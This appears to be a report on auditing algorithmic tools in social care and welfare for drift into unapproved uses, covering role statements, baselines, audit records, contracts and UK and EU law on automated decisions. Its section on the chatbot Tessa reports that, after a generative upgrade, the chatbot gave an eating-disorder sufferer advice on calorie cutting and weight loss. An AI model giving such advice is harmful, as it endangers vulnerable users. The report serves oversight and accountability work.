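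Staff use the agency's own tool, 7ei, to score seven aspects of a case, such as the child's relationships, and track them over time. If one declines, the team consults a clinical supervisor. Staff have less reason to distort a score that leads to advice than one that sets a foster parent's income, although the agency also spent heavily on training and meetings to make 7ei work.

### The chatbot Tessa

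Researchers built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). The version they tested could give only answers that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the work, said they chose this design because AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders. The company Cass ran the chatbot as a free service.

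In 2022, Cass made what its founder called a "systems upgrade", which added generative AI to the question-and-answer feature, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). Tessa could now produce answers that no expert had written. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

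Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA had approved this use. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and that it would have refused. Both could be partly right if the contract permitted upgrades in general terms and nobody explained what this one did. They also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass attributed that answer to the original script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Cass also said NEDA had reported a problem with the generative feature that came up in early 2023, but NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant.

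Tessa's audience may have changed as well. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and begin to "pivot" to AI, including Tessa. The charity later said that these were separate decisions and that it had never meant to suggest the chatbot could replace human contact. But people who would have called the helpline were now likely to try Tessa, which was designed for prevention. Some of them were already ill, so even the original script would have needed a new review for these users.

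NEDA could have detected the supplier's change unusually easily. A scripted chatbot can give only approved answers, so a staff member could have asked Tessa the same 30 questions each month and compared the replies with the script. A single reply outside the script would have shown that something had changed, even if its advice was harmless. A tool designed to generate its own text has no such script, but services can still save a set of questions, ask them again over time, and look for new kinds of answers.

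### From support towards control

These examples don't suggest that tools change in any particular direction, but Dedyaev argues that welfare systems move towards control more easily than back towards support. In his view, most of them contain elements of both, a mixture he calls *support-control convergence*. He calls the tendency to move towards control an institutional ratchet.

Dedyaev distinguishes help from control mainly by who bears the loss when a system wrongly flags somebody. If Los Angeles County wrongly predicts that a person will become homeless, it may spend money on help that person didn't need. If Michigan wrongly flags a claimant for fraud, the claimant loses benefits and faces a penalty. A system can therefore move towards control without taking on a new task, for example if appeals become harder to win. Dedyaev treats this shift as different from function creep, though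 both can happen together.

Tools tend to take on purposes whose results agencies can easily count. Suppose one agency's tool stops 200 benefit payments worth $2,000 each, and another's helps prevent 40 evictions. By the end of the year, the first agency can report $400,000 saved, even if some of the claimants were entitled to the money. The second must work out how many families would have lost their homes without help, which requires a comparison group and probably several years. A finance committee looking for results is likely to find the first figure more useful. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked for evidence.

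Dedyaev traced six US systems through official documents, court records, journalism and research. He scored each system at two or three points in time on matters such as appeals, human oversight and the consequences of errors.

| System | What it does | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| New York unemployment fraud detection | Flags suspected benefit fraud | Towards control; an emergency tool became permanent |
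| Michigan MiDAS | Identified fraud and set penalties | Towards control, then partly back |
| Illinois Medicaid managed care | Assigns people to health plans | Towards control as the scheme spread across the state |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Scores reports about children | No overall movement |
| Washington foster care | Helps identify young people leaving care who need support | Remained supportive |
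| Los Angeles County homelessness prevention | Identifies people to offer help | No movement towards control |

Only three of the six moved towards control, so Dedyaev limits his claim to certain designs, chiefly those where an output can lead to a penalty and people review that output late or not at all. Los Angeles has no penalty to impose, and its staff use their judgement before any decision is made. Washington's legislature twice passed laws that reinforced the supportive purpose. Both places also developed ways to measure the harm prevented, which suggests that the problem lies in what agencies choose to count rather than in prevention itself.

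Dedyaev's most dramatic evidence comes from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided unemployment fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. During that period, the state wrongly accused around 40,000 people. He says a single administrative decision started this, while reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

The dates don't support that contrast very well. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) dates the end of automated fraud decisions to August 2015, less than two years after the first disputed cases. The $20 million settlement didn't receive final court approval until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). So the long delay was mostly in compensating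 people, which matters a great deal to someone who has lost a house but is different from being unable to turn a system off. Besides the settlement, the agency was refunding $20.8 million in 2017, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

It is also doubtful that MiDAS drifted at all. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that Michigan was in financial trouble and wanted from the beginning to reduce fraud and raise revenue. The state's auditor had found that the unemployment agency had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Drift would require a supportive system that slowly became something else, but Michigan appears to have decided to automate fraud findings and then done so badly.

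Removing staff from the decisions was only part of what went wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also applied a bad rule, and some staff involvement evidently did not stop it. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early state review found 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. The completed review reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided, according to MIRS News Service. But by May 2017 the agency had also reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed in which staff had some involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to earn $400 in every week, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

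Without MiDAS, the evidence for gradual movement is thin. In Illinois the legislature wrote the scheme into law, so the decision was public even if few patients followed the debate. New York comes closest to drift, because a tool introduced in the 2020 crisis became permanent and then spread to another programme. Dedyaev chose all six cases to illustrate parts of his theory, scored them alone, and published the work as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. He acknowledges that public conflicts leave more documents, so quieter changes may be missing. He also argues against crisis as a rival explanation by claiming that MiDAS emerged from the pandemic, but MiDAS was already deciding cases in 2013.

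His point about counting is more convincing than the ratchet, and a service can check it easily. The auditor compares the benefits listed in a tool's original business case with those in its latest annual report. If the promised benefit was earlier help for families but the report lists only money saved, the auditor should ask whether the tool's use has changed too.

### How a service finds unapproved uses

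The usual starting point is an inventory, which should list each use of a tool separately because a tool can be repurposed without any change to the software. "Risk score, screening team, new reports" and "risk score, family support team, closures" should be two entries, each with the date of approval and the name of the person who gave it. Whoever compiles the inventory should ask teams where each output goes next, since a score sent outside the screening team in a weekly spreadsheet may reach people nobody expected. Checking licences, supplier invoices and browser extensions will turn up other tools. The inventory should also include AI features inside ordinary office software, which are easy to miss.

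Staff may not declare a use they suspect is against the rules, or they may not know the rules. Most of the 103 US social workers surveyed by University at Buffalo researchers said their employers gave little guidance and had few policies on AI, according to *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026). Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 24% of 155 social workers in England said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Neither sample is large enough to show what a particular council's staff do.

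An anonymous staff survey can reveal unapproved uses of AI tools if it asks about specific actions. Staff will answer no to "Do you let AI make decisions?", so it is better to ask for the last three things they used an AI tool for, and whether their manager knew about each. The survey should not ask for both job title and team, because in a team of six that could identify the respondent.

The survey can also help estimate how many uses are missing from the inventory. Suppose the inventory lists 20 uses and the survey finds 15, ten of which (two-thirds) were already listed. If the inventory includes the same share of all uses, there are about 30 in total. The two methods together found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because people who hide a use from the inventory may also leave it out of a survey.

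A service needs a named person to read the supplier's release notes before each new version goes live. This person should look for new kinds of output, new data, new groups of users, and features that the supplier has switched on by default. A phrase like "enhanced question and answer feature" could describe a faster search or a chatbot that writes its own medical advice, so this person has to ask the supplier what it means. Because release notes may leave things out, the service should also run its saved test questions after each update.

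Forums can bring up uses that no checklist covers. The Social Care Institute for Excellence has set up quarterly AI Practice Surgeries, where English councils can raise new problems and pass them on to the Department of Health and Social Care. Fifty-four people attended the first, on 5 August 2026, according to Lacey. It focused on consent, and one session is too few to judge whether the surgeries will uncover unapproved uses. Contributors said the existing routes for sharing such problems were inconsistent and sometimes depended on individual initiative.

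A council can run a smaller version in its own team meetings, setting aside ten minutes a month for staff to describe new ways they have used a tool. Staff will need to know that an honest report won't lead straight to discipline, unless someone has been reckless with a person's safety or data. Lacey's contributors recognised that banning AI may lead people to hide their use of it. Someone should reply to each report within a few weeks with a decision to approve the use, test it or stop it, because staff who hear nothing may reasonably assume they can carry on.

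## Setting up the audit: a written role, a baseline and access

If a service finds its screening scores on a list of cases to close, it can call this a breach only if someone wrote down what the scores were for. Many services have only a sentence saying that the tool "supports professional judgement", which no evidence could contradict. Workers can say the score supported their judgement whether they read the file and rang the school before looking at it or just looked at it and clicked "accept".

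Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores reports about children, describes the score's role in both vague and checkable terms. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county writes that in most cases the score "does not replace clinical judgment", which is too vague for an auditor to check. It also writes that it does not use the score for investigative decisions or share it beyond call screening, and access logs could show whether staff keep to that. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county set this limit because the score might bias investigators who visit the home.

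Even a clearly worded role is hard to audit if two documents disagree about it. On the same page, the county says staff must investigate a report whose score reaches the highest levels. But Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the flag on such reports as a default that staff may depart from. Staff followed it in 61% of flagged cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Depending on which document applies, the other 39% were either breaches or a sign that staff were still deciding for themselves. The documents may describe different periods, but an auditor still needs to know which rule applied when.

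### A role statement for a risk score

A role statement sets out a tool's intended role in writing, using only clauses that an auditor can check against evidence. The example below is for an imaginary council that scores new child protection reports.

| Clause | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Users: only the screening workers and supervisors on the attached list may open a score. | The access log includes anyone else, or scores turn up in another team's spreadsheet. |
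| Decision: staff use the score only to help decide whether to investigate a new report, offer lighter help or take no action. | Closure notes, panel minutes or court reports mention the score. |
| Clients: the tool scores only children under 18 who live in the area and have no open case. | The output file includes an adult, a child from elsewhere or a child with an open case. |
| Inputs: the tool uses only the data fields on the attached list. | The supplier's current list has a field that the council's list lacks. |
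| Timing: the score appears only after the worker has saved a provisional decision. | The log shows a score on screen before that decision was saved. |
| Worker's record: the worker gives a reason for the provisional decision and, if she changes it, a reason for the change. | Reasons are missing, identical across cases, or mention only the score. |
| Forbidden uses: nobody uses the score to close cases, schedule visits or assess staff. | Low-scoring cases close faster than before, or a staff appraisal mentions scores. |
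| Version: the approval covers version 2.1. | The log shows a different version number. |
| Owner: the head of screening answers for the tool and can suspend it. | The owner has left, or does not know that the role is hers. |
| Review date: approval ends on 1 March unless the owner signs a review. | The log shows scores after that date and the council has no signed review. |

The timing clause is the main protection against substitution, because it produces a record of what the worker thought before the tool could influence her. It adds perhaps a minute to each report, and a hurried worker may enter "investigate" every time just to see the score. An auditor could spot this because the worker's provisional decisions would hardly vary.

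Some breaches, such as reading a score off a colleague's screen, aren't recorded, so a log can prove that a breach happened but not that none did. Before adopting a clause, the owner can ask somebody outside the team which record would show a breach. If that person can't name one, the clause needs rewriting.

### The baseline

To tell whether practice has changed, an auditor also needs baseline measurements of how staff judged cases before the tool arrived or in its first weeks. For the risk score, the council would record what share of reports staff investigate, how long they take and which records they open, broken down by type of report and group of families.

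It would also record what happened afterwards. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) examined workload and two measures of accuracy in Allegheny's screening. They checked whether more investigations led to further action and whether fewer screened-out children were the subject of another report within two months. Neither accuracy measure proves a decision was right, since abuse can go unreported for far longer than two months, but a service can calculate both from ordinary records.

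Ideally, the tool runs for a few months before launch with its scores hidden. Staff decide as usual while the council stores the tool's score for each report, which shows how often staff agree with the tool when they can't see its scores. Suppose they agree on 78% of reports. If agreement rises to 85% after launch and stays there, staff may be using the score as the council intended. If it keeps rising towards 98%, with the same version and a similar mix of cases, staff are probably deferring to the tool more. Managers may reasonably object to hiding a high score for a child who could be in danger. A supervisor could check the high-scoring reports at the end of each day, once the workers' decisions are on record.

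How long a baseline takes depends on the number of cases. If a council receives 200 reports a month and investigates about 40%, one month's figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Three months reduce it to about 4 points, and a year to about 2. Three months would miss seasonal changes, such as the drop in reports from schools in August. The council could therefore take a full year of investigation rates from existing records, and spend three months collecting data that takes extra work, such as how long decisions take.

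Staff opinions of the tool belong in the baseline too. In an early survey by Allegheny County (2019), 72% of call screeners said a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time. If nobody had such doubts three years later and the tool had not improved, an auditor would want to know why.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other things change over the same period. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) partly deals with this by using a comparison group that the tool could not affect: reports in a legal category that staff must investigate whatever the score. Staff have discretion over the rest. Suppose the share of investigations that lead to services rises from 40% to 50% for discretionary reports, and from 40% to 47% for mandatory ones. Only 3 of the 10 percentage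 points might then be due to the tool, assuming both shares would have changed by the same amount without it.

Each new version of the tool needs a new baseline. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), version 2 replaced version 1 in December 2018, just after the period that the 61% figure covers. Comparing that figure with a later one would not separate a change in the tool from a change in the staff.

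If a tool is already in use without a baseline, the service can still recover part of one. Decisions made before the tool arrived should be in the case system, and the service can run the tool on the same reports to see how often staff would have agreed with it. The developers may have trained the model on some of those cases, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The service can also look at decisions staff made without the tool during outages, or in teams that adopted it later. But it can't recover how long workers used to spend on a case if no system recorded it, and staff memories are a poor substitute. It should then measure current practice and record the date. A baseline taken in the tool's third year can reveal later drift, but staff may already have been deferring to the tool by then.

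### Records and contract terms

A case system may keep only the latest state of each record, which isn't enough for an audit of role drift. The auditor needs four things:

- The output as the worker first saw it. If the tool recalculates scores overnight, the auditor may find a 3 where the worker saw an 8.
- Edits to the output and to the data behind it. These would have exposed the Polish clerks who chose answers to get the profile they wanted.
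- Timestamps for the provisional decision, the first view of the score and the final decision.
- The version history, including the settings and data fields behind each output.

Research on AI auditing mostly concerns access to the tool itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them query a system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends also giving them access to the system's inner workings, documentation, data and deployment details. The inner workings matter less for role drift, and an auditor can't learn who opened a risk score or what they did next by querying it.

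A service should secure these records before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. It can borrow wording from the EU's model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes these as non-binding templates, updated in March 2025, with one version for "high-risk" systems and another for the rest. Only the high-risk version includes detailed audit provisions, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, so a council using the other version would have to add its own.

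Even the high-risk version may leave a gap. In the text from the European Commission (2025), "data sets" are those used in developing the system. Logs of what staff did with the tool after launch may fall outside that definition, so the contract should name them. Useful terms would include the following:

- The supplier keeps the four kinds of record for at least two years and exports them on request in a format the service can open.
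- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version, explains what it changes, and leaves new features off until the owner approves them.
- The previous version stays available for testing for six months.
- The service may appoint any auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, and the supplier can't refuse access by claiming trade secrecy.
- These rights continue for a year after the contract ends.

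Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that US agencies keep much of this information in one file. The file would cover the tool's role in decisions, its owner, its change log and the agency's audit rights. It would also record whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. If a supplier withheld something as a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why. This is a legal scholar's proposal, not current law, but a council could start such a file without a court requiring it.

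Logs of how a tool is used also record how staff work. A manager who ranked workers by speed from these logs would be using them for something other than the audit, and staff would soon learn to produce timestamps that make them look fast. The service should also set written limits on how the logs can be used.

### What outsiders found in Denmark

Some auditors have no contract to rely on. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) examined Decision Support, a risk score that a Danish research team developed for child protection. Notifications of concern about children rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019, and social workers had to make an initial assessment of each within 24 hours. Two municipalities tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

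Hansen and colleagues obtained the model's formula and some documentation through a freedom of information request. They could not see the training data because it was too sensitive, and the developers declined to share the code or evaluation results. But the formula combined nine facts about a child, such as age and recent notifications, and was simple enough to calculate by hand. The researchers created fictional children, changed one fact at a time along with any facts tied to it, and compared the scores, which ran from 1 to 10.

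Age had a very large effect on the score. A 17-year-old with no reported concerns scored 8, while a newborn scored 6 after a notification about a parent's substance abuse. In the formula, being 13 years older adds about as much to the raw score as a report of physical or sexual abuse. The 17-year-old's profile is artificial, since nobody would run the tool on a teenager without a notification, but there was a similar case in the pilot. A two-year-old referred for suspected neglect scored 1, the lowest score. The social worker had scored the child 9 and kept that score.

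The researchers also criticised the developers for putting all the data on a common scale before separating the test cases from the training cases, which can make a model look better than it is. With around 120,000 notifications, this probably made little difference.

The choice of outcomes is more worrying. A child counted as maltreated in the model if, within six months, social workers placed the child in care or started certain other kinds of support. A high score could therefore lead social workers to place a child in care, and that placement would then count as a correct prediction. Checking accuracy after launch would not reveal this problem, which is another reason to collect outcomes beforehand.

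Workers in the pilot gave their own score before seeing the tool's, so it's possible to see how the tool influenced them. They changed their score in 21% of cases. One worker had given a 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, and raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's 10. Hansen and colleagues take the 21% as a sign of some trust in the tool, but they couldn't tell whether the changes were improvements because they didn't know the children's real circumstances.

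Hansen and colleagues urged municipalities not to use the tool. Its developers paused further planned pilots of a new version after legal experts questioned testing it on real cases. The audit is strong evidence about the formula but weaker evidence about how staff used it, because for that the researchers relied on observations and interviews by a member of the development team. Their method would also be much harder to apply to a large language model, which has no short formula to recalculate.

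### Choosing an auditor

A service can use its own staff, the supplier or somebody independent, and each has a weakness.

| Auditor | Knowledge | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Knows the work and the staff, but may lack statistical skill | Good for case records; depends on the supplier for some logs | Works for the managers who chose the tool, and may share their blind spots |
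| Supplier | Knows the tool best, but may know little about local practice | Good for the tool; limited for case records | Wants the service to renew the contract |
| Independent | Can compare services, but has to learn the local work | Only what the contract, the law or goodwill provides | Usually the smallest, though it depends on who pays |

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for independent reviewers. They call it assurance rather than auditing because it examines how an organisation builds and runs a tool as well as the results, and can begin before launch. Reviewers interview people from leaders to end users, collect documents, and grade each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One of the four overall grades means the reviewers had too little access to judge. Other auditors should use a similar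 grade, because reporting that they found no breach is misleading if they never saw the logs.

The researchers tried the process on a company's retired document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, which was still in testing. In 11 interviews, they learned that the company had built its tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI. At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one user had no way to find out how it affected people. After that much turnover, a written role statement may be the only reliable account of what the tool was for. The same user struggled with the interview questions, so an auditor should probably not ask social workers about "problem formulation".

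This is early evidence. Kim and colleagues were testing their own framework, collected no data or performance results from either tool, and interviewed nobody who needed housing. Six outside experts were mostly positive after a ten-minute presentation, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review. That is a good reason to include one in the contract and budget from the start.

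Most services would do best with both an internal auditor, who can check frequently, and an independent one, who visits once a year and chooses which cases to examine. The supplier should provide and explain the records, but not judge them. Small councils could lend each other analysts, which is cheap, although councils that audit each other may be lenient.

### Continuing a use and expanding it

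The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) treats continuing to use a tool and expanding its use as separate decisions. To continue, an agency should consider whether the tool is still useful and needed, and have measures for deciding when to retire it. Before expanding, it should identify the conditions, if any, under which wider use is appropriate. Auditors then look for a record of those conditions.

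A busy committee can easily treat renewing a tool and extending its use as one decision. Suppose a paper called "Renewal of the screening score" reports that screening has gone well, then proposes keeping the score for two more years and extending its use to the family support team. The good results are a reason to renew, but the extension should have its own vote, role statement and baseline.

GAO also suggests that auditors collect assessments of how work is divided between people and the AI system, which would help them check whether staff have time to disagree with the system. The framework's recommended practice on drift covers model drift but not role drift. GAO included a practice if at least two independent sources considered it important, and it asked experts to comment on the draft. The framework is therefore a record of expert opinion. It leaves each service to decide what performance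 is acceptable.

### An audit calendar

GAO advises more frequent monitoring where a wrong output would do more harm. For a child protection score, a reasonable calendar might be:

| When | What to check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The role statement, the baseline and a trial export of the logs | Owner and internal auditor |
| Six weeks after launch | Whether the logs are complete and provisional decisions come first | Internal auditor |
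| Every three months | Users, version, a sample of written reasons, and changes from the baseline | Internal auditor |
| Every year | Every clause of the role statement, with staff interviews, before the service decides whether to continue | Independent auditor |

A chatbot that only explains opening hours could manage with the annual check and a monthly set of test questions.

Events such as a serious incident, a court's criticism of a decision that involved the tool, the discovery of an unlisted use, or the owner's departure should trigger an extra audit. So should a sharp rise in caseload, even if nobody has changed the tool, and any measure that moves outside the range the service set in advance.

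The service needs a threshold for when a new version requires an audit, or it will either audit every minor fix or ignore a major change. Caputo would require US agencies to give notice of updates that materially affect outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected, and would also consider changes to the model's basic design. A council could check for material changes by running 500 old reports through both versions. It might order an extra audit if more than 25 reports moved to a different risk band, or if most of those that moved came from one group of families. The right number is debatable, but the council should choose it before seeing the results.

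## What the law counts as human judgement

While social workers make the decisions and a score only informs them, a council has the ordinary duties of any organisation that handles personal data. If the workers come to accept whatever the score suggests, a regulator or court may conclude that the software is making the decisions, and stricter rules then apply. This can happen even if the council hasn't bought new software or rewritten a policy. A role statement is evidence of what the council intended, but the legal tests depend mostly on what staff did.

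### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Because of the word "solely", a service could apparently avoid the rule simply by having an employee click "accept".

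The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied information. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree, carry out or end a contract.

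The Court was partly concerned that the woman could be left without an explanation if only the lender counted as having made a decision. The lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed her no explanation under these rules.

The Court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. Polish clerks appear to have followed their system's profiles about as often, overriding fewer than 1 in 100, although the ruling came four years after Poland abandoned that system.

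The ruling's meaning is less clear for a council that calculates its own scores, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and much of the Court's concern was about that separation. Where one council both scores a family and decides what to do, a court can ask whether the social worker played a genuine part in the decision. The ruling is more awkward for a company that scores families for several councils, because the same score could count as a decision in a council whose staff follow it but only as information in one whose staff weigh it.

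### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, and the UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means evaluating a person by automated means, so it includes risk scores.

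The Act applies a different test to the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, an override button that nobody presses might be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. Parliament worded the test for everyone else differently, which suggests that a council must do more than provide an override button.

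Lawyers and public bodies have begun to set out what human review might require. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, meaningful and competent rather than token. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, which concerns recruitment, adds that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A social worker who reads the file after the letter has gone out would be too late to influence the decision. Even a careful reviewer may lack the authority to change it if she needs a manager's permission to depart from the score.

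The test applies to each decision, so an average can't show whether a particular decision meets it. The team with time to check only 24 of its 40 daily recommendations could make 24 decisions with meaningful human involvement and 16 without. A family challenging one of the 16 would want to know what the worker did with their report, which the team's healthy override rate wouldn't show.

If a significant decision turns out to be solely automated, the legal consequences depend on the type of data used. For ordinary personal data, the service may go ahead with safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change in the law as one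 "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

That description fits human services badly, because a stricter rule covers "special category" data such as health, ethnicity and religion. A service may not use automation alone to take a significant decision based even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is both that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and that there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

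Social care records contain a lot of health information. Suppose a child protection score uses a mother's history of depression, and staff stop questioning the score. She is unlikely to have consented, so the council would have to show that the law required or authorised an automated decision. It is debatable whether a general duty to look into possible harm to a child does so. Letting the score replace staff judgement could therefore make the decision unlawful. Charities also can't take significant decisions by automation alone if they process data under the "recognised legitimate interests" ground, which covers safeguarding among other purposes.

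The new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An auditor who finds that staff began deferring to the tool in 2025 may have to apply the old Article 22 to some decisions and the new rules to others.

The standard is also still changing. On 31 March, the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. Under any of these standards, a service that records what its reviewers do will be better able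 to show meaningful human involvement than one that has only a policy.

Courts can examine human judgement without using data protection law. In the Cornwall case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the family court described a sliding scale of AI use. Transcription and help with spelling were low-risk, while generating a whole expert report from notes was unacceptable. The court accepted that it may be hard to distinguish helping with presentation from writing the report. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has since recommended that experts declare any AI use that generates or influences the substance of a report. A social worker's ordinary assessment is not expert evidence, but it may well come before the same judge.

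### Selecting benefit claims for review

In DWP's trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, the legal question is which step counts as the decision. The model helps choose which claims are reviewed, and staff decide what happens to them afterwards. IBTimes UK reports that the department credits the wider review programme with saving £1.7 billion.

People with correct claims who are selected for review may have to find documents, answer questions and wait to learn whether their income will change. If 21% of reviews identify a payment error, 790 of every 1,000 people reviewed go through this with no error found. The 21% isn't a result from the trial, and the model may do better, but even a rate of 35% would leave 650. The Administrative Fairness Lab has said that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the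 UK, so the burden may also fall unevenly.

A careful reviewer can correct a payment but can't undo an unnecessary review. She also never sees the claims that the model didn't select for review. Some of those claimants may be getting too little money, which a review might have found.

Selecting a claim for review may or may not be an automated decision in the legal sense. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* explains that the rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. The ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, which could easily include selection. It is harder to tell whether selection is significant. DWP could say that a review changes nobody's entitlement until a member of staff acts. A claimant could reply that the review is itself a serious intrusion,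 particularly if failing to answer could stop the payments.

The third condition depends on what officials do with the model's list. A human is involved in selection if officials read each suggested claim and reject some, but not if the list goes straight to reviewers, even though a human later decides on payment. If all three conditions were met, DWP would have to give claimants information about their selection and a way to contest it. That would be hard to reconcile with its position that some of the criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

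DWP's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply to the trial and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. That promise would be much easier to check if the department published a threshold for expected performance.

### Guidance and inspection in Britain

The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly published guidance for England on 20 November 2026. It consists of a main document and a quick guide for practitioners. It is primarily for local authorities, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. The two departments call it foundational and expect to add to it. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.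 Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Organisations are the right ones to hold this responsibility, because a social worker can't reduce her own caseload or rewrite the supplier's contract.

The guidance is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law merely by departing from it. The council's legal duties come from other sources, including data protection law.

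The government's announcement measures success mainly by time saved. Peterborough's AI assistant, Hey Geraldine, gives staff instant guidance based on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes on each, or roughly 300 hours in total. The announcement doesn't report how often staff checked the answers. That figure would help in judging whether they use Hey Geraldine as a reference or as a substitute for asking a colleague.

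Separate guidance for adult care providers, published by the Department of Health and Social Care in September, requires care staff to review an AI-written care plan "to make sure it's accurate". Checking accuracy is a narrower test than judgement, because every fact in a plan could be right and the plan could still leave out a resident's wish to keep cooking for herself if the software gave more weight to the risk of burns.

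Scotland's interim guidance goes further on what happens after launch. McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the heads of health boards, councils and care partnerships on 17 August, ahead of a full national framework. They treat risk assessment as continuous, because risks can change once a system is in use, and ask organisations to plan from the start for re-evaluating or retiring a tool. They encourage every organisation to have a multidisciplinary AI oversight group, or at least to be clear about who does that job. They say AI should support professional judgement rather than replace it, with "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that affect people, but they leave each organisation to work out what counts as appropriate.

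It also warns that organisations should understand what a note-taking tool can do and whether its capabilities could make it a medical device in law. If an update adds suggested diagnoses to a transcription tool, a different regulator might therefore become involved, even if staff still call the tool a note-taker.

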